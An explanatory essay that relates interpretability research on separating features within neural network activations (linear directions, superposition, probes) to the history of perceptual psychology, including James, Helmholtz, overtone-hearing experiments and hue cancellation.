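# Isolating elementary features from composite activations in neural networks

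## Features, directions and mixed activations

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of simple steps. Training sets the numerical details of those steps automatically, so nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the lists should represent. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. One list usually carries many pieces of information at once, such as that a text is in French, that it is polite and that it mentions a dog. Isolating a feature means recovering one of those pieces from the composite. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in asking how a listener comes to hear one overtone within a musical note, and whether colours and tastes have elements at all.

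Researchers want to isolate single features mostly for practical reasons. They can then use features to explain an output, watch for a worrying feature while the model runs, or change one feature without changing the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work towards all of these aims, much of it intended to make AI systems safer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of changing a feature. Adly Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model's text shifted towards the bridge.

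### Layers, neurons and activations

Each step of the network is a layer. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and the computation of layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer giving the output. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, and a neuron is one coordinate of that list. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own activation at every layer (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

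We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. With two neurons this space is a plane, and in large models it has thousands of dimensions. A direction in the space is a fixed ratio between neuron values, such as three units of the first neuron for every four of the second.

Researchers use the word *feature* for two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the vehicle, a component inside the model such as a neuron or a direction, from the content, the property of the input that the component stands for, such as positive sentiment. Joshi and colleagues use only the vehicle sense and define a feature as any subspace, meaningful or not. The content sense is more useful for asking what a network has stored. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and its feature direction is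 the vector that the feature adds to the activation.

### The linear representation hypothesis

That talk of adding already contains an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, build their account of it on a sum of this form:

h ≈ Σ fᵢwᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation for one input, and i numbers the features. The strength fᵢ is a number that measures how much of feature i the input has, and it is zero when the feature is absent. The vector wᵢ, called the feature direction, has as many coordinates as h and, unlike fᵢ, is the same for every input. The sign Σ means a sum over all features, and ≈ allows for a remainder that no feature explains.

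Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the idea with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline is about tennis, names two players, concerns a championship match in England and reports a lopsided win. Each of these properties adds its direction to the activation, scaled by its strength. The features for cats and for algebraic geometry have strength zero, so they add nothing. Sparsity is the condition that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input. It matters because there may be far more possible features than neurons, yet describing any single headline takes only a few of them.

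In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that the linear representation hypothesis requires only the map from features to activations to be linear. Computing a feature, such as whether a text is in French, may still take a good deal of nonlinear computation. They also give a reason to expect a linear map. The next layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a feature in a single step if it is stored along a direction, but not if it is stored nonlinearly.

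The early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, since the GloVe word vectors reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails can be called an exception. They recommend claiming linearity only for a specified feature, layer, model and dataset. That seems right, and it means the equation above has to be checked for each feature.

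### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features. "The text is in French" has the direction w₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and "the text is polite" has the direction w₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). On some input the strengths are 0.8 and 0.5. The activation is then

h = 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.48 − 0.40, 0.64 + 0.30) = (0.08, 0.94).

The neurons' activations are 0.08 and 0.94, and neither value is the strength of a feature. The first is near zero even though both features are active, because French raises it by 0.48 and politeness lowers it by 0.40. The second is not enough to determine either feature's strength, because a text with no politeness and a French strength of 1.175 would also give 0.94.

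Yet the two strengths are still there in full. To read one, project the activation onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products:

w₁ · h = 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.048 + 0.752 = 0.8

w₂ · h = −0.8 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.94 = −0.064 + 0.564 = 0.5

This works because each direction has length one and the two are orthogonal, or at right angles, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Politeness therefore adds nothing to the reading for French, and vice versa. The feature directions have only been rotated away from the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a 45-degree rotation. So finding a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated properties, does not by itself show superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions.

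Whether a network has any reason to align features with neurons depends on the layer. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, keep a running total called the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues observe, for word vectors, that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the whole space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with different coordinates. The axes do matter where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Take a polite English text with strength 0 for French and 0.5 for politeness, so that h = (−0.4, 0.3). The ReLU turns this into (0, 0.3), and projection now gives 0.24 for French, which is absent, and 0.18 for politeness instead of 0.5. Storing features in rotated directions can therefore cause errors in such a layer, which gives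 the network some reason to align them with the axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word *neuron* for them. They add that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will align with it.

### Four senses of "elementary"

The equation does not determine which features are elementary. Suppose one feature is "there is a cat" and another is "there is a car". The same activations can also be described using "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as the features, each with a suitable direction. Elhage and colleagues find it natural to call the first pair features and the second pair mixtures, but they admit that a feature is hard to define. Defining it as any function of the input would include the mixtures. Defining it as any property that people understand would exclude properties nobody has noticed yet, such as a chemical structure that a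 network might rely on to predict how proteins fold. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

Sparsity offers some help. A picture of a cat alone needs one nonzero strength in the ordinary vocabulary and two in the strange one, where it is half the sum plus half the difference. If most pictures show one or the other, "cat" and "car" give the shorter descriptions. But a short description is only one thing a person might want from an element, and in practice people call a feature elementary for at least four reasons:

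- An observer cannot perceive any parts in it.
- One human concept, usually one word, names it.
- It is a generating factor, one of the separate quantities that produced the data.
- The network's own computation uses it as a unit.

An orange patch on a computer screen shows how different tests of what is elementary can disagree. English has a single word for the colour, so it is elementary by the test of naming. It may not be elementary to an observer, because in the tradition of the physiologist Ewald Hering only red, yellow, green and blue look unmixed, and orange looks like a reddish yellow. The screen produces the patch from red and green light, with no yellow light. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) examined which hues most excite or inhibit the units of image networks trained on ordinary red-green-blue pictures. It found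 a preference for green and magenta, although magenta is a blend in Hering's account.

The example has two limitations. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes that the hues that look pure do not map neatly onto any well-understood property of light or of the visual system. Also, the hue that most excites a unit shows what the unit responds to, but not what later layers do with its output.

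A network trained on modular addition is a firmer example of a network whose elementary features differ from human concepts. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examined such a network. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. Each training example came from two numbers, a and b, but the network represents each number as cosines and sines at a handful of frequencies ω, so a search for a "number seven" element would look for the wrong thing. The last layer contains cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), which follow from products of the separate waves, as in cos ω(a+b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb. The study lists fits at two frequencies, both with relative error below 1%.

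Barez and colleagues therefore treat only some of the concepts in a network as understandable to humans. They add that most research still focuses on the concepts people can readily understand.

### Present, readable, identified

Saying that a given feature was found in an activation can mean several things, which Shi and colleagues grade by strength. The weakest claim is that the feature is present, meaning that some method predicts it from the activation better than would be possible without the activation. A stronger claim is that the feature's value can be read to a stated accuracy by a stated kind of reader. A still stronger claim, identification, is that the feature's own direction wᵢ has been found, except for its sign, scale and place in the numbering.

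An activation can contain a feature that a linear probe fails to read reliably. Lee and colleagues describe a network, trained on move records of the board game Othello, that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple predictors that learn from labelled examples to read a property off an activation. Probes trained to tell whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes trained to tell whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, so the colour was recoverable even though linear probes could not reliably read it as black or white.

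A vector that reads a feature's value perfectly can still differ from the direction that the feature adds to an activation. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to the first. Projecting an activation onto (1, 0) gives the first feature's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) gives the first feature's value exactly, because the second feature's contribution cancels: 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. An engineer who wants to monitor the first feature therefore needs (1, −0.75). Inserting that feature into an activation requires (1, 0) instead, and using the wrong vector could do damage.

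Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question. To answer it, researchers must intervene, which means deliberately changing the activation and observing the output. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe accurately predicted a property, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Identifying features also requires evidence of how activations vary across many inputs, because the single activation (0.08, 0.94) fits any pair of perpendicular directions equally well. Peng and colleagues point out that two features cannot be disentangled if they rise and fall together on every input. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always changed together in a dataset, a method could recover their joint variation without finding either feature.

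## How perception singles out one quality in a mixture

Features that always change together are hard to separate in a dataset. William James made the same point about qualities in experience in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, people would probably not tell coldness from wetness. Likewise, if things grew steadily hotter with height above the ground, one word would do for both "hot" and "high".

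James, an American psychologist and philosopher, was answering the English associationists. They held that the mind assembles its idea of a thing, such as a tree, from separate sensations of colour, roughness and smell. James replied that the mind also takes wholes apart, and that people arrive at simple sensations only through careful analysis. An object with the qualities a, b, c and d first makes a single impression, abcd, and only further experience resolves it into parts. His account of that further experience comes down to four claims:

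- Nobody can analyse an impression whose elements never occur apart.
- A person who already knows an element separately can pick it out of a compound.
- A quality that keeps changing its company becomes detached from that company.
- Where a quality never occurs alone, the mind can only extend a direction of difference towards an imagined end point.

Some of the best tests of these claims use hearing, because an experimenter can build a sound from known parts and then ask what a listener hears in it.

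### Qualities that never come apart

James's claim about inseparable qualities applies to those that always occur in the same group and never outside it. He thought the body provides examples that come close to this. To look at a closer object, a person turns both eyes inwards and refocuses their lenses. These adjustments go together so regularly that people ordinarily cannot feel either one alone. Practice with prisms, which change how far the eyes must turn while the focus stays the same, can teach them to tell the two apart.

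James's most contentious example was emotion. An emotion always comes with bodily feelings such as quick breathing and a pounding heart, so he held that nobody can isolate it as a purely mental state, and he strongly doubted that any such state exists. His premise doesn't justify that doubt, because coldness and wetness would still be two properties in his imaginary world even if nobody could tell them apart.

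Listeners can separate some mixtures the first time they hear them. A musical note is a sum of pure tones, called partials, whose frequencies are normally whole-number multiples of the lowest one. Moore, Glasberg and Peters (1986), in *Thresholds for hearing mistuned partials as separate tones in harmonic complexes*, found that listeners hear a partial as a separate tone if it is far enough from its proper multiple. McDermott, Wrobleski and Oxenham (2011), in *Recovering sound sources from embedded repetition*, list other cues: listeners tend to group components that start and stop together, or that seem to come from the same place. These habits may come from evolution or from earlier learning. Either way, people can separate some mixtures without having heard the particular parts on their own, so James's claim should be limited to mixtures that lack such cues.

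McDermott and his co-authors built such mixtures from unfamiliar synthetic sounds, each about 0.3 seconds long, whose energy varied smoothly over time and frequency as it does in speech and animal calls. The sounds had no harmonic structure or abrupt onsets. Ten listeners heard two of them at once, followed by a single probe sound, and judged whether the probe had been in the mixture. The wrong probes never had more energy than the mixture at any point, so listeners could not reject them by noticing something the mixture lacked. The score ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

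When listeners heard only a single mixture, they scored at chance, even after considerable practice. Yet they easily told the same sounds apart when they heard them alone, and they could tell two mixtures apart when only the target sound differed. The relevant information had therefore reached them, but they could not hear the mixture as two sounds, and most mixtures seemed to be a single sound that did not resemble the target. Playing the same mixture ten times in a row did not make the target any more apparent. This is close to the case James described, because the mixture repeats without change and its sounds occur nowhere else, though ten repetitions cannot establish his "never".

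### Listening for a known overtone

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz advised anyone who wanted to hear an overtone to sound it alone first and then listen for it in the full note. In a passage that James quotes, Helmholtz explains that people rarely hear pure tones in daily life, so they have only a vague memory of what to listen for. To pick out the overtone, they need a fresh memory of it and undisturbed concentration.

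James thought that the remembered tone strengthens its match in the compound and weakens the rest. He gave the example of asafoetida, a pungent spice that is not obvious in Worcestershire sauce to anyone who has never tasted it separately. A listening exercise from Simon Fraser University prepares the listener in a similar way, by alternating a plain note with versions in which the third, fifth or seventh harmonic is louder (the nth harmonic has n times the fundamental frequency). The listener tries to keep hearing that harmonic when the plain note returns.

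Helmholtz also argued that people do not hear overtones unprompted because they usually want to know which instruments are playing or what each person is saying. The partials of a violin note repeatedly arrive in the same combination, so the combination becomes a sign of the violin. Hearing the partials as separate tones could even mislead a listener about how many instruments are playing. Whether the unnoticed overtone was already part of the sensation is a separate dispute.

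The ear limits how much preparation can help. The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* describes a method that Plomp introduced in 1964, in which listeners heard complex tones with 12 equally strong partials and were given two comparison tones. One comparison tone matched a partial, and the other lay halfway between that partial and a neighbouring one. Listeners had to choose the tone that the complex contained. They succeeded only when the partial was far enough in frequency from its neighbours, whether or not the partials formed a harmonic series.

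How far is far enough depends on the inner ear. Each place along the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue inside it, responds best to one frequency and less strongly to nearby ones, so the membrane works like a row of overlapping filters. Moore, Glasberg and Jepsen (2009), in *Effects of pulsing of the target tone on the audibility of partials*, use a frequency scale on which one unit corresponds to the width of one filter:

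E = 21.4 log₁₀(0.00437f + 1)

Here f is the frequency in hertz. Moore and Ohgushi proposed in 1993 that listeners can pick out a partial with 75% accuracy when it lies about 1.25 units from its neighbours. The harmonics of a note with a 200 Hz fundamental are spaced 200 Hz apart, but on this scale they get closer together as they rise. The gap between the fourth and fifth harmonics is 1.65 units, the next gap is 1.40, and the gap between the sixth and seventh is 1.22. The fifth harmonic is therefore far enough from both neighbours, the sixth is slightly too close to the seventh, and higher harmonics are closer still. Several experiments on notes with fundamentals between 100 and 400 Hz roughly agree with this rule, putting the limit somewhere between the fifth and the eighth harmonic.

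*Effects of level and frequency on the audibility of partials* examined tones with even closer spacing. Listeners scored close to chance on inner partials only 0.75 units apart, but still did well on the highest and lowest partials, which each have a neighbour on only one side. Every trial began with a pure tone close to the partial in question, which gave listeners much of the preparation that Helmholtz recommended. They knew roughly what to listen for, but could not reliably pick out the inner partials because the ear had blurred them together.

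Prior knowledge can fail even when the ear has preserved the necessary detail. In some trials, McDermott and colleagues played the probe before the mixture, so listeners knew which sound to search for. This helped slightly overall, but scores remained statistically indistinguishable from chance. James was right that separate acquaintance with an element can help, but it does not ensure that a person will find that element in a mixture.

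Practice also seems to matter. Soderquist, in *Frequency analysis and the critical band* (1970), found that professional musicians were better than nonmusicians at analysing complex tones, and suggested that musicians' ears had narrower filters. But Fine and Moore measured the filters in 1993 and found no difference in width. *Psychoacoustics* therefore attributes the musicians' advantage to their greater experience, which lets them use some other mechanism more efficiently. This fits Helmholtz's emphasis on training, though people who already hear overtones well may also be more likely to become musicians.

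James cites a comparable effect in touch. Volkmann and Fechner tested how far apart two compass points had to be before a person felt them as two. At the start of one session, the points had to be one Paris line (about 2.3 millimetres) apart on the tip of the little finger. After practice with the other fingers only, half that distance was enough. James thought this resembled the overtone case, in that a clear impression of doubleness in one place helps a person notice a fainter one elsewhere. However, a threshold of this kind also falls if people simply become more willing to answer "two", which weakens the evidence.

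More recent research also considers knowledge of the rest of the mixture, which James left out. *Noise schemas aid hearing in noise* found that listeners use the predictable statistical structure of background noise to separate other sounds from it. *Auditory scene analysis in music* considers it highly plausible that knowing a musical style helps a listener follow one part among several, but notes that experiments on this are still relatively scarce.

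### Changes in strength and company

Few qualities ever occur alone, so James could not explain most cases of picking one out by saying that people had already met it separately. He proposed that a quality a may stand out when its strength changes relative to the rest, as when abcd becomes Abcd, or when it appears with different qualities, as in aefg. He thought the second kind of change was more effective.

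Experimenters can change the relative strength of one partial by switching it on and off while the rest of the tone continues. When Bernstein and Oxenham did this in 2003, their listeners picked out harmonics up to about the tenth, well above the earlier limits, with 75% accuracy. They pulsed the partial to help listeners find it, and assumed that this would not change the ear's resolution. Moore and colleagues suspected that pulsing also changed the ear's response. Auditory nerve fibres respond less and less to a continuous tone (adaptation) and recover during silence. A partial that returns after a gap may therefore produce a stronger response than its uninterrupted neighbours.

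To test this, they played tones with 11 partials to four musically trained listeners. Each trial began with a probe tone slightly above or below one partial, and listeners judged whether the partial was higher or lower than the probe. Both the probe and the partial pulsed on and off. Listeners did better when the gaps between pulses were longer and when the switching was more gradual. In a second experiment, listeners only had to detect which of two tones contained a pulsed partial, so they had little doubt about where to attend, yet the results followed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that recovery from adaptation accounts for part of the benefit. A change of strength helps, as James expected, but partly because of how the ear responds before the mind makes any comparison.

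A quality becomes easier to single out when its accompanying qualities change. James called this the law of dissociation by varying concomitants, and illustrated it with an example from the philosopher James Martineau. Someone who sees a red ivory ball for the first time does not notice its colour separately. If a white ball replaces it, the colour stands out, and if an egg then replaces the white ball, the shape does too.

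James admitted that the reason this happens was "a little of a mystery". Herbert Spencer had suggested that the shared quality stands out because it occurs more often than any of the qualities that accompany it. James objected that people often notice the novelty instead. For example, a boy who has only seen ships with lengthwise sails will go home and talk about the crosswise sails after seeing a square-rigged ship, though he may never put into words how the familiar ones hang.

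McDermott and colleagues separated the effect of repeating a sound from the effect of varying the sounds mixed with it. In one experiment, every sequence contained the target sound ten times, but the number of different mixtures varied from one to ten. Listeners performed near chance when they heard the same mixture ten times, and they improved steadily as the number of different mixtures increased. When the researchers instead presented each mixture only once, two different mixtures were enough to improve performance significantly, and performance levelled off at about five.

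In another comparison, the target coincided with every other distractor in a sequence that alternated between varying sounds and one repeated sound. Listeners identified the target well above chance when it coincided with the varying distractors. Shifting the sequence by one position paired the target with the repeated distractor instead, and listeners generally could not identify it. Listeners also improved when the target was always paired with the same distractor, if the distractor started up to 120 milliseconds earlier or later from one presentation to the next.

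McDermott and his co-authors describe a simple procedure that could produce this result. Adding a second sound generally raises the energy at each time and frequency. If two mixtures contain the same target, the target is therefore unlikely to have more energy at any point than the smaller of the two values found there. The following invented example uses four frequency bands and assumes that energies simply add:

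| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Target with companion A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Target with companion B | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Smaller value of the two mixtures | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last row equals the target because no band received extra energy in both mixtures. If companion A had been present both times, the last row would have been the mixture, 5, 4, 4, 0, however often it was played. The full procedure also aligns the mixtures in time by finding the shift at which its current estimate best matches the incoming sound. McDermott and his co-authors present the procedure as a proof of concept and do not claim that it matches human performance.

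The accompanying sounds must also leave gaps in different places. Listeners could not do the task when the sounds were samples of white noise, which has energy at all frequencies and so leaves no gaps.

Assmann, Kapolowicz and Montazeri later replicated the main finding in *Unsupervised repetition enables rapid perceptual learning* (2021). In *Sound Segregation via Embedded Repetition Is Robust to Inattention* (2015), Masutomi, Barascud and colleagues gave listeners a second task that required continuous monitoring while the target recurred with ten different distractors. Repetition still allowed listeners to separate the target. Helmholtz had asked for undisturbed concentration, and James made attention a condition of all analysis. Attention may be necessary for a deliberate search for an overtone, but the requirement seems too strong for sounds that recur in changing mixtures.

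### Whether a listener must know the element first

James sometimes went beyond saying that separate knowledge helps, and wrote that people can discriminate *only* those elements of an impression that they already know and can imagine separately. If he meant elements they had encountered alone, the repetition experiments refute the claim. The targets were new sounds, each used in only one trial of an experiment, and listeners heard them only in mixtures until the probe. Listeners could still distinguish a target from the same sound played backwards, so they had learned how it unfolded in time as well as its average mix of frequencies.

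James allowed, however, that a person might become acquainted with an element in some way other than meeting it alone, and his law of changing company describes one such way. On this reading the experiments are consistent with his view, since the changing mixtures acquaint the listener with the target, which the listener then recognises in the probe. But the "only" then adds very little, because it no longer requires any knowledge from before the mixtures and so cannot explain how a listener begins to separate them. The law of changing company can explain this, and the evidence gives good reason to keep the law and drop the requirement of earlier acquaintance.

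*Segregating Complex Sound Sources through Temporal Coherence* (Krishnan, Elhilali and Shamma, 2014) describes a computer algorithm that separates mixed sounds by grouping frequency channels whose activity rises and falls together. It needs no training on the sounds it separates, but it can use a memory of the wanted sound.

The support for James's law covers a much shorter period than he had in mind. When McDermott and colleagues spaced out six presentations of a target, short gaps did not reduce performance, but it fell steadily as the gaps grew to about a second and a half. James was writing about qualities such as red and round, which people meet in different objects over years, so other kinds of memory must be involved. He also expected that someone who had detached a quality would find it in any later compound, but the experiments did not test whether listeners who had learned a target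 could hear it in a new mixture.

It is also uncertain whether the result extends to the other senses. McDermott and his colleagues suggest that repetition might also reveal individual odours and visual objects, but they note that visual objects hide one another instead of adding together as sounds do. Smell may present a different problem. James thought it almost impossible to compare two smells or tastes at the same moment.

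### The direction of dryness

An experimenter can play a synthetic sound alone to check whether the listener has recovered it, but many qualities can't be checked this way. James's example is "dry" wine. Wines form a series from sweet to dry, and sugar provides a nearly pure case of sweetness, but nobody has tasted dryness by itself. A drinker can still notice that one wine is drier than another and imagine that direction continuing to an extreme. James thought that people form their ideas of all abstract qualities in this way. He argued that even red always reaches the eye with some white in it. Abstraction is therefore never complete, because a person notices a direction and imagines its end point without ever experiencing the pure quality.

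Suppose that two wines differ in only one quality, with strength 2 in the first and 5 in the second, and that this quality adds to the rest of the taste. Subtracting the first taste from the second removes everything they share and leaves three units of the quality, so finding its direction doesn't require a pure sample. Under the linear representation hypothesis, if two inputs differ in only one feature, the difference between their activations is likewise a multiple of that feature's direction.

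The subtraction does not locate the zero point, since strengths of 12 and 15 would leave the same difference. It also cannot be used to tell which end of the series is the presence of something and which is its absence. Winemakers, for example, call a wine dry when it contains little sugar, so the dry end of the direction may be only a lack of sweetness, although James expected that a person who came across pure dryness would probably recognise it. If the drier wine is also more acidic, the subtraction will mix acidity into the direction.

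James's conclusion that abstraction can never be complete is too strong for sounds. In the four-band example, two impure mixtures were enough to recover the target exactly, because each left a different part of it uncovered. The procedure that McDermott and his co-authors tried on synthetic sounds also came close to the true target after several mixtures. Their listeners did not score perfectly, which fits James's weaker claim that people form "a pretty good notion" of the direction in which each quality differs from the rest. His argument still fully applies when the same other sound is present in every mixture. If every mixture in the example had contained the same faint hum, the smaller values would have contained it too.

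## Whether perceived qualities have fixed elements

A listener who has learned to pick an overtone out of a note may feel that it was there all along. The overtone was present in the air, but psychologists of the late nineteenth century disagreed about whether it was also part of the listener's earlier experience, or whether listening for it produced a new one.

### The search for elementary sensations

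Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, wanted psychology to break experience down into elements and then explain how they combine. His outline of the subject, *Grundriss*, recognises two kinds of element, sensations and simple feelings, and holds that psychologists reach them by abstraction. *Outlines of Psychology*, by his student Oswald Külpe (1901), likewise begins with the elements and then describes two ways they connect: fusion, as in a chord or the union of a colour's hue with its brightness, and colligation, the arrangement of elements in space and time.

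Edward Titchener's *Experimental Psychology* (1901) turned this programme into a laboratory course. He compared sensations to the cells of the body and treated them as the limit of analysis. He advised students to study sensations before analysing anything complex, because otherwise they would not recognise a sensation if they came across one. Helmholtz gave similar advice about overtones, but he could check with an instrument that the overtone was in the note. A student who has memorised a list of sensations may simply report what is on the list. Titchener recognised a smaller version of this danger and warned experimenters not to hint at the result they expected, because observers tend to report what is expected of them.

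The German psychologist Carl Stumpf gave the best-studied example of fusion in his *Tonpsychologie* (1890). Two tones played together can sound like one, and he found that this happens most with the octave, then the fifth, then the fourth. Stumpf believed that both tones are present in the experience even when the listener notices only one sound, and that they remain fused after the listener learns to hear both.

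Titchener's manual includes a class experiment for ranking intervals by how strongly their notes fuse. The experimenter plays single notes and pairs of notes on mouth organs for two seconds each, in irregular order, and the observer says whether each sound is one note or more. After at least 25 trials with each of twelve intervals, the interval with the most errors counts as the most fused. The errors measure how easily people mistake a pair for a single note, but they can't be used to choose between Stumpf's explanation, in which the listener has two sensations but fails to separate them, and a simpler one, in which the two notes together cause a single sensation.

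Madison Bentley, who worked with Titchener at Cornell University, tried to build an experience from its supposed elements. In *The Synthetic Experiment* (1900) he argued that wetness is a blend of pressure and cold. When observers dipped a finger into cool liquid inside a thin rubber covering, they felt wetness even though the skin stayed dry. This is good evidence that pressure and cold can cause a feeling of wetness, but weaker evidence that the feeling contains them as parts. Similarly, a screen makes orange partly from green light, but viewers see no green in the orange.

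The analysts also disagreed about how many elements there were. Titchener considered a dull blue as simple a sensation as a vivid blue, and white as simple as red, even though white light is usually a mixture of many wavelengths. By counting every quality that people could distinguish but not analyse, he arrived in 1896 at more than 40,000 sensations, most of them visual. Hering's followers recognised only four elementary hues, along with black and white, because they wanted qualities from which people could describe all the other colours.

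### Unnoticed sensations

James rejected the inference that details people notice after analysing an object must already have been in their experience of it. People infer this because they assume the earlier experience would otherwise have had gaps. James called this the "psychologist's fallacy" because it credits a simpler state of mind with knowledge that belongs to a later one. An untrained and a trained listener hear the same note in different mental states, and training replaces the earlier state without revealing its parts. James added that everyone stops analysing somewhere, and that a dog stops at different units from a great naturalist.

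James also argued that different states of mind can know the same pain without all containing it. He rejected the common assumption that every thought about toothache must include at least a faint feeling of toothache. Someone may, for example, remember a past attack of gout with pleasure because it is over. By the same reasoning, two experiences of one chord need not share a set of component sensations.

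James also considered whether all experiences could differ only in how much of some ingredient they contain. If X is what the members of a series share and d is the ingredient, the series would run X + d, X + 2d, X + 3d. This might describe notes that differ only in loudness. But notes also differ in pitch, which would require a different ingredient, d′, and no amount of d could explain the difference in quality between d and d′. The argument is effective against reducing experience to a single element, but it does little to refute Wundt or Titchener, who accepted many elements.

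Wolfgang Köhler, later a founder of Gestalt psychology, which gave priority to organised wholes over separate sensations, criticised the analysts' method in a 1913 paper on unnoticed sensations and errors of judgment. Many psychologists assumed that the same stimulation of a sense organ always produces the same sensation. A grey patch looks lighter on black than on white, which seems to refute this assumption. Its defenders could reply that the two sensations are the same and that the observer misjudges them. If an observer did not report an expected sensation, they could say that it was present but unnoticed. Köhler objected that no observation could then count against the assumption. He showed that its defenders needed some independent reason to believe in unnoticed sensations, though he did not prove that such sensations are impossible.

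The analysts can meet this demand by stating in advance what effect an unnoticed element should have. In the experiments by McDermott and colleagues, for example, the target sound affected how listeners compared two mixtures before they could pick it out of either, and the experiments could have found no such effect. James could accept this and still deny that the target was part of the experience, and it is hard to think of a result that would settle that disagreement. Later researchers made more progress by asking questions they could answer from people's choices, errors and response times.

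### Four unmixed hues

The philosophical article *Unique Hues* defines a unique hue as one that a person does not experience as a mixture of other hues. Unique blue, for instance, is neither reddish nor greenish. Hering's four unique hues form two opposed pairs, since no colour looks both red and green, or both blue and yellow.

In the 1950s Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson devised a way to measure these oppositions, called hue cancellation, and in 1957 they used the results to argue for Hering's theory. For a light that looks orange, the procedure works as follows:

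1. The observer looks at the light, which has a single wavelength, and notices that it is both reddish and yellowish.
2. The observer adds green light until the mixture looks neither reddish nor greenish. The amount of green needed is the measure of the original light's redness.
3. Starting again from the original light, the observer adds blue until the mixture looks neither yellowish nor bluish. The amount of blue measures its yellowness.
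4. The observer repeats the procedure across the spectrum, using red light to cancel greenness and yellow light to cancel blueness.

The measurements form two curves, one for red and green and the other for yellow and blue. Only yellow or blue remains where the red–green curve crosses zero. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* describes a unique hue as the hue seen when the other opponent process is in balance.

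The procedure cannot provide independent evidence that there are exactly four elementary hues, because those four are already named in the instructions. In *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023) argue that the procedure does not reveal opposed processes in the brain either. They simulated an observer that represented every light by three numbers and did no further processing. A computer adjusted the amounts of the cancelling lights until each mixture matched a grey. The resulting curves closely resembled the human ones, whether the three numbers stood for the responses of the eye's light receptors, the red, green and blue values of a digital image, or opponent signals.

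The choice of cancelling lights explains most of this. The simulations used the wavelengths used for one of the two original observers: 475 nanometres for blue, 500 for green, 580 for yellow and 700 for red. As Vila-Tomás and colleagues moved away from these wavelengths, the curves looked less and less like the human ones. In a simplified example, grey is the point (0, 0) on a plane and the test light is at (3, 2). Adding three units of a light in the direction (−1, 0) and two units of a light in the direction (0, −1) brings it to grey. Adding 2.5 units in the direction (−1, −1) and half a unit in the direction (−1, 1) also brings it to grey. The amounts therefore describe the colour's position relative to whichever lights the experimenter has chosen.

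Hurvich and Jameson's observers had to judge when a light stopped looking reddish, even though it still looked yellow, while the simulated observer only had to match a grey. Vila-Tomás and colleagues do not think this difference matters, because a person could go on to cancel the yellow too. But Hering's theory is about how colours look, and the simulation does not explain why a certain yellow looks free of red. The simulation is a stronger argument against the claim that the shape of the curves reveals how the brain processes colour.

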